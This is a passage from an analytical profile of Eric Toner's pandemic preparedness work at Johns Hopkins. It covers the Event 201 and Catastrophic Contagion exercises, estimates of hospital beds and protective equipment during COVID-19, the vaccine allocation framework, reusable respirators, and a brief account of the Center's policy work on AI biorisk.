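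The numbers support him. Nautilus reported that the fictional virus killed 10% of those infected, so 65 million deaths would mean about 650 million infections, or less than a tenth of humanity. Yet in the scenario the pandemic is already slowing because fewer people remain susceptible, which is hard to reconcile with so few infections unless the model left out many mild ones. COVID-19 was less deadly than the fictional virus but spread faster. Each infected person passed it to an estimated 2 to 2.5 others early on, compared with 1.7 in the exercise. WHO later estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021.

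In November 2019, Toner said in Pearce's *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* that once a severe pandemic is under way, "your options are very limited." But in April 2020 he told Axios, for *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far*, that he had not envisioned how much social distancing would be possible or how much capacity hospitals would be able to add. It was early to judge, and many hospitals were overwhelmed later. He also said that cooperation between governments and companies had been largely missing in the first three months.

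Toner also argued for a new body, linked to WHO but outside it, to coordinate the response to pandemics. He said that WHO's constraints meant the world needed a body with "some political heft and some degree of authority" over both governments and companies. According to Axios, most of the leaders at Event 201 had agreed that one was needed, but COVID-19 interrupted a plan to spend the next year working out the details. The idea is not among the seven published recommendations, so Toner's interview is better evidence of his own view than of a settled position among the partners.

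A body separate from WHO might move faster and deal more easily with companies, but it is unclear where its authority would come from. Countries already disregard WHO's rules when the political pressure is strong enough. In 2014 the United States came close to stopping air travel from the countries with Ebola, which would have violated the International Health Regulations it had agreed to follow. Governments could ignore a separate body just as easily unless they gave it money to distribute or powers they have so far refused to give WHO.

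### Catastrophic Contagion

The Center ran its next exercise of this kind, Catastrophic Contagion, in Brussels on October 23, 2022, with WHO and the Gates Foundation. The players were ten current and former health ministers and senior officials from countries including Senegal, Rwanda, India and Germany, along with Bill Gates. They acted as an emergency advisory board to WHO during a fictional pandemic that was deadlier than COVID-19 and mostly affected children and young people.

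Toner's exact role in *Catastrophic Contagion* is unclear. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named a leader for the two earlier exercises but not for this one. It lists him first among the 13 staff members it thanks, and the list is not alphabetical, so he probably had a large part in the exercise.

Although the players had all lived through COVID-19, they still disagreed about whether countries should restrict travel or close schools. In Clade X, by contrast, the health experts had been confident that a travel ban was a mistake. The Center concluded that leaders should work through such decisions in advance, because they may have little time to contain an outbreak. It also recommended an international network of public health leaders who would plan together between epidemics and help one another during them. The network would give governments expert advice but would not have the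 authority that Toner had wanted for his coordinating body.

Recent experience could also hinder players. Toner told Jacob Stern of The Atlantic, for *What the Pandemic Simulations Missed*, that some "kept coming back to" what they had done during COVID-19, even though the designers had given them a different disease.

The designers had set the scenario in 2025, and the conspiracy theories returned. Two YouTube hosts told viewers that Gates and WHO had announced the date of the next pandemic, though no such pandemic occurred in 2025. Science Feedback's *Simulation exercises such as “Catastrophic Contagion” are a normal part* (2023) replied that this was like blaming fire departments for fires because they hold drills.

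### What exercises can achieve

Stern credits the designers of the pre-2020 exercises with foreseeing overwhelmed hospitals, ineffective travel bans and poor coordination between levels of government. They did not foresee how quickly companies would develop vaccines, how bitter the politics of masks and vaccines would become, or how much the virus would evolve. The usual reply is that exercises are meant to prepare people for possible events, not to predict the future.

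Event 201's designers ruled out a vaccine in the first year, and the first Covid-19 vaccination campaigns did begin about a year after the outbreak. The scenario then ran to 18 months with no vaccine, whereas several Covid-19 vaccines were in wide use by that point. Still, players learn more from planning for a long wait than from assuming a vaccine will arrive early.

The reply works less well for the political backlash. A leader might reject public health advice, and an exercise meant to prepare people should include that possibility. Clade X made it harder to see because the Center chose experienced players who respected expertise. Even those who leaned toward a travel ban deferred to the health officials. Toner concluded that the problem lay in the systems, not the people. In 2020 Beth Cameron, who had led the White House's pandemic preparedness office under President Obama, concluded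 nearly the opposite about the United States, saying that it had the right tools and was choosing not to use them. The Center seems to have accepted some of this criticism, since Catastrophic Contagion took account of governments' attitudes toward expert advice.

Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, made a different complaint. He told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists often concentrated on containing the first cases and developing a vaccine, and neglected the "middle game" of testing, treating and quarantining people in between. Clade X showed the consequences of a weak middle game, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's third goal addressed it, but later discussions focused more on vaccines.

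The effect of exercises on policy is also doubtful. Thomas Inglesby, the Center's director, says Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm helped persuade Congress to act on biological threats. But the anthrax attacks came within months of Dark Winter and would probably have persuaded Congress anyway. McCown, who ran a series of influenza games in the following decade, told NPR that other national security issues crowded out pandemics (Michigan Public, 2020). By 2020, J. Stephen Morrison, who had welcomed the players to the CSIS replay of Clade X, wondered whether simulations alone could ever make policymakers act, or whether they had to live through an epidemic. He cited Taiwan, which had held outbreak exercises every year since SARS and had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths by August 2020.

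Jennifer Nuzzo, who was on the Clade X team and later directed Brown University's Pandemic Center, wants more functional exercises, in which people actually carry out the work. She told Stern that many failures during COVID-19 happened because the country had not practiced enough of what it was supposedly able to do. For example, the CDC began shipping its first coronavirus tests in February 2020, and within days public health laboratories found that they did not work. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories said that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing.

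Tabletop exercises are still useful in ways that functional exercises cannot easily match. No one can rehearse a global travel ban, and a cabinet secretary is more likely to give up a day for a discussion than a week for a drill. Chugh, Akande and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, describe how tabletop exercises were also used to strengthen national plans in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia.

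But many weaknesses appear only when people do the work, and some are easy to find. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* describes surprise drills in which researchers sent pretend patients to health care facilities. Staff screened for symptoms in 93% of cases but asked about exposure to avian flu in only 10%.

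## COVID-19 and the work since 2020

On February 27, 2020, four months after Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic, Toner and Waldhorn published instructions in *Clinicians' Biosecurity News*, the newsletter Toner managed, on how hospitals should prepare for COVID-19. They adapted their 2006 influenza recommendations because neither the US government nor WHO had released detailed projections for COVID-19 and the new disease seemed to spread much as influenza does.

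A second article, *How Should U.S. Hospitals Prepare for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)?* (Chopra, Toner and colleagues, 2020), appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine on March 11. When it was written, the United States had reported 423 cases and 19 deaths. Waldhorn was again a co-author, along with two physicians from the University of Michigan. The journal's contributions note lists only Toner as analyzing and interpreting the data.

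### Counting the beds

The United States had about 95,000 critical care beds, including surgical and specialty beds. Chopra and colleagues wrote that the country might need almost twice as many if COVID-19 resembled the influenza pandemics of 1957 or 1968, and they called this a conservative estimate. They took the estimate from earlier work and did not show the calculation.

The HHS planning assumptions that Toner and Waldhorn used in February allow a rough check. The table's first two rows give those assumptions. The last two rows convert patient numbers into beds needed, assuming that admissions are spread evenly over three months and that patients stay 11 days in the hospital, or 8 days in intensive care. Those lengths of stay come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Assumptions of US PPE Needs* (2020), which drew on data from the health care company Kaiser.

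| | Moderate pandemic (like 1957 or 1968) | Very severe pandemic (like 1918) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients admitted to a hospital | 1 million | 9.6 million |
| Patients needing intensive care | 200,000 | 2.9 million |
| Average hospital beds in use | 122,000 | 1.17 million |
| Average intensive care beds in use | 18,000 | 258,000 |

In the moderate case, "almost twice" looks too high. Almost twice the 95,000 intensive care beds is close to the 200,000 patients who would need intensive care over the whole pandemic, but they would not all need it at once. Peak demand would be well above the average of 18,000 beds, and other patients would already be in many of the 95,000. Even if every bed were already full, though, the need would be about one and a half times the supply, because Toner's own 2006 study estimated that influenza patients would need 46% of intensive care beds in a moderate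 pandemic. In the very severe case, "almost twice" is far too low.

The advice did not depend on the exact figure. Both articles recommended that each hospital be ready to free at least 30% of its beds, or about 49 beds in an average hospital of 164. Toner and Waldhorn allowed a week for this. They thought a hospital could free 10% to 20% within hours by speeding up discharges, putting two patients in each single room and opening closed areas, if it had the staff. It could add another 10% within days by putting beds in lobbies, waiting areas and classrooms. They also advised hospitals in each region to plan together so that within two weeks they could take in a number of COVID-19 patients equal to at least 200% of their licensed beds.

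The two targets roughly match the two scenarios. Thirty percent of the country's million or so hospital beds is about 300,000, well above the average need in a moderate pandemic. A pandemic like that of 1918 would require more beds than the country has, and only something like the 200% target would be enough. The article explained how to find the first 30% but not the rest. A bed in a lobby is also not equipped for intensive care. For the sickest patients, Toner and Waldhorn suggested using operating rooms, recovery rooms and catheterization laboratories.

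### What hospitals ran short of

New York City had five weeks to act on the February advice. Its hospital admissions peaked on April 3 at 1,650 a day, according to the slides for a talk by Toner (2020), in *Crisis Standards of Care*. If patients kept arriving at that rate and stayed 11 days each, they would fill about 18,000 beds, as many as 110 average hospitals have. Toner also mentions many reports of overwhelmed hospitals.

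In January 2022 Toner told Virginia Medicine that no hospital had been prepared for the stresses of COVID-19. He listed an early lack of protective equipment, "what we thought was going to be a critical lack of ventilators," a lack of treatments and, by then, a critical lack of staff.

The equipment shortage was the one the February article could do least about. It told hospitals to hold enough masks for three weeks and buy whatever protective equipment they could, while admitting that supplies were already limited. A hospital that had put off buying until then was competing with every other hospital for the same boxes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited* cites a White House task force's own figures, which show supplies of N95 respirators, surgical masks, gowns and nitrile gloves falling short of demand in March and April.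 (An N95 is a close-fitting disposable mask that filters out at least 95% of fine airborne particles.)

The article had listed staffing among its four priorities and suggested child care for workers whose children's schools had closed, quick training for retired clinicians, dentists and veterinarians, and overtime and long shifts in the COVID-19 units. Most of this suits a local outbreak lasting weeks or a few months, the kind the authors had in mind. Overtime works poorly in an emergency nearly two years old, and it may well wear people out and make the later shortage worse.

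### Estimating the need for protective equipment

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credits Toner with work on estimating how much protective equipment the whole country needed. He had told National Geographic early on that an influenza model was "a good way to estimate that at this point." By April 18, 2020, the Center could start from actual COVID-19 deaths and work backward to the number of patients:

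1. The country had 31,500 confirmed deaths. The Center doubled this three times, assuming that the wave was half over, that half of the deaths among current cases were still to come and that only half of all deaths were being confirmed. That gave 252,000 deaths.
2. It assumed that 70% of deaths happened in intensive care and that half of intensive care patients died, which implies about 353,000 intensive care patients.
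3. It assumed that a quarter of hospital patients needed intensive care, which implies about 1.4 million admissions.

The Center then multiplied the number of patients by the protective equipment their caregivers would use. Each patient in intensive care required 340 gloves, 20 gowns and 6 N95 respirators a day. Over 8-day stays, this came to about 960 million gloves and 17 million respirators for intensive care alone. For the general public, the Center assumed that three-quarters of the 300 million people who were not housebound would wear a new mask every five days, which would take 45 million masks a day.

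The estimate for hospitals depends most on the three doublings. If any one of them was unwarranted, the estimate falls by half, and in April 2020 nobody could be sure of any of them.

The estimate also assumed less protection than Toner had advised. In February he and Waldhorn had called for N95 respirators for every health care worker in direct contact with COVID-19 patients. The April figures assumed that staff on ordinary wards would wear them only for procedures that spray virus into the air, such as putting in a breathing tube, and that nursing homes would not use them at all. The estimate therefore reflects what hospitals would use while conserving supplies, and meeting the February standard would have taken considerably more respirators.

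### Who should get the vaccine first

In August 2020, when at least 165 candidate vaccines were in development and none was yet authorized in the United States, Toner and 17 coauthors published a plan for allocating the first doses, *Interim Framework for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation and Distribution in the United States* (Toner, Barnill and colleagues, 2020). Toner was first author, and his coauthors included several bioethicists from Johns Hopkins. They started from three values: promoting the common good, treating people fairly, and earning the public's trust in the decision. They then considered which groups had the strongest claims to the first doses.

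The first tier had three kinds of people, in no order of rank:

- those most essential to the COVID-19 response, such as health workers treating COVID-19 patients, ambulance crews and vaccine makers
- those at greatest risk of severe illness and death, including everyone aged 65 or older, together with their caregivers
- those most essential to keeping society running, such as bus drivers, food supply workers and teachers

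They were chosen mainly because vaccinating them would probably prevent the most harm overall. Fairness was another reason, since essential workers were running risks for other people's benefit, and Black and Latino people, who were dying at disproportionate rates, were overrepresented among these workers. The second tier covered the rest of the health system, other essential services, people who would struggle to get care if they fell ill, and people whose work or housing exposed them to infection, such as farmworkers and residents of shelters.

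The framework departed from the federal government's 2018 plan for a severe influenza pandemic. It left the military and police out of the first tier because they were mostly young and healthy. It left children out too, since COVID-19 rarely made them severely ill.

The first tier was difficult to manage because it was so large. People over 65 and people with high-risk conditions alone came to about 93 million, and the team expected that early supplies might cover no more than those two groups. Choosing among them brought the principles into conflict. People in their late 80s were much more likely to die than people in their late 60s, but a younger person who dies loses more years of life. The framework gave both arguments without resolving the conflict. It did place health care workers ahead of meat processing workers, even at equal risk, because health care workers are harder to replace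 and a temporary plant closure is unlikely to threaten the food supply.

Toner and colleagues called all of these groups candidates and declined to make firm recommendations. They admitted that they had relied on their own judgment without consulting the public widely, an awkward gap in a plan where public trust is one of three basic values. They urged a national discussion to fill it.

On December 1, 2020, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines recommended starting with health care personnel and residents of long-term care facilities, according to *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (2021). The framework's top tier also included most of those people. But the committee chose a far smaller first group than the framework did, and it did not separate workers treating COVID-19 patients from other health care personnel. The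 overlap is weak evidence that the framework influenced the committee, because almost any plan that aimed to prevent deaths and keep hospitals open would have put these groups near the front.

### Crisis standards of care

The February article also recommended that hospitals decide in advance how to ration intensive care and ventilators, and that they never leave the decision to one person. Toner returned to the subject in his December 2020 talk on New York. He then chaired the 12-member committee that planned a series of workshops on crisis standards of care for the National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine.

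The workshops revisited national guidance from 2009 and 2012 in light of the pandemic, focusing on disaster planning, staffing, the law and equity, according to the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19*. Toner chaired the committee that chose the topics and speakers, which shows his standing in the field. Three rapporteurs, Snair, Attal-Juncqua and Wollek (2022), wrote the proceedings, and the opinions in them are those of the participants who expressed them, not necessarily Toner's.

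### Better masks and reusable respirators

Toner's next large project was meant to prevent another equipment shortage. He co-authored an October 2021 report on how the federal government could sustain a market for good masks between pandemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *New Report* (2021) describes policies on developing, making and stockpiling masks and respirators for health workers, other workers and the public.

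A stockpile solves only part of this problem, because factories that lose their customers when a pandemic ends will not be there for the next one. Demand between pandemics would help keep them open. Toner told Virginia Medicine he hoped that after the pandemic Americans would wear masks when they were sick and in crowded public places during flu season, as people do in Taiwan and Singapore, though he did not want people to wear them every day.

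He then led a project on reusable respirators, which published its report in July 2024 after discussions with stakeholders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic* lists Open Philanthropy and Effective Giving as its funders. By the Center's April 2020 figures, caring for one intensive-care patient would use six disposable respirators a day, or 48 over an 8-day stay. A hospital that bought reusable ones before an emergency could keep using them instead of having to find more, but it would need to find the money in a year without an emergency.

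### Why primary care doctors were left out

In December 2021, Toner co-authored a study of how primary care doctors and public health agencies had worked together during the pandemic. He and his colleagues interviewed many practitioners and found that the two groups mostly had not worked together. Toner told Virginia Medicine that each group was "in their silo." Primary care doctors did not get protective equipment, and nobody asked them to help with early testing or contact tracing. They also gave fewer vaccinations than they could have.

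The main exceptions were federally qualified health centers, clinics that mostly treat poor patients, many of them immigrants. Toner thought they could work more closely with public health agencies because the federal government paid part of their costs. This fits his older argument that health care providers cooperate when somebody funds it. But these clinics differ from ordinary practices in other ways, including whom they treat, so the interviews cannot show that federal money was the reason.

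The study concluded that involving primary care doctors would have sped up testing, improved contact tracing and increased acceptance of vaccines. This is plausible because many people trust their own doctor more than a health department, but it is still a judgment about what would have happened. Primary care had been neglected before COVID-19 as well. Toner's own coalition in Baltimore County had included no primary care practices, although he had co-founded such a practice.

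### Data for disasters

In *Data and Disasters*, Hick, Toner and colleagues (2023) addressed a problem found in all of Toner's work on coalitions, which is that hospitals can share beds, staff and supplies only if somebody knows where they are. The five authors, all physicians, argued that emergency planners need standard ways to collect and analyze this information, protections for patients' privacy, and advance agreements about who decides where resources go. They wanted the federal government to define what data hospitals must report and to support common reporting systems.

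Toner had earlier wanted HHS to let local people design coalitions. The 2023 paper recommends more uniformity, which makes sense for data. Two regions can run their coalitions quite differently and still help each other, but they can't easily transfer patients if they use different rules for counting a bed as "available."

Hick and colleagues also called for using artificial intelligence to analyze emergency data. This is the clearest reference to AI in work published under Toner's name, and it concerns using AI to help manage hospitals in a disaster.

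### The Center's work on AI

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's own work on AI deals mostly with a different subject, the biological dangers AI could create. The Center's *AIxBio* names two as especially important to govern. AI could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and it could help people create new pathogens able to start a pandemic. The Center's list of work on these risks includes congressional testimony from December 17, 2025, and several papers from 2026, including one on governing the biological data used in AI systems. The list doesn't name authors, so it doesn't show whether Toner contributed to any of them.

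Where the Center does name people, they are Toner's colleagues. Inglesby testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in health care in November 2023. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (2024), by Melissa Hopkins, Jassi Pannu, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua and Inglesby, advised a national commission on biotechnology to recommend mandatory testing of highly capable AI models for pandemic-level risks before release. It also called for companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Toner knew at least three of the four through other work, including Hopkins, who was on his respirator project, and Attal-Juncqua, who was a rapporteur for the workshops he chaired.

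Toner's profile at the Center lists his main interests as health care preparedness for catastrophes, pandemic influenza and the medical response to bioterrorism, and it mentions no work on AI. His 2018 remarks about engineered viruses concerned what a group of extremists might do, and they don't show whether he shares his colleagues' views on AI.
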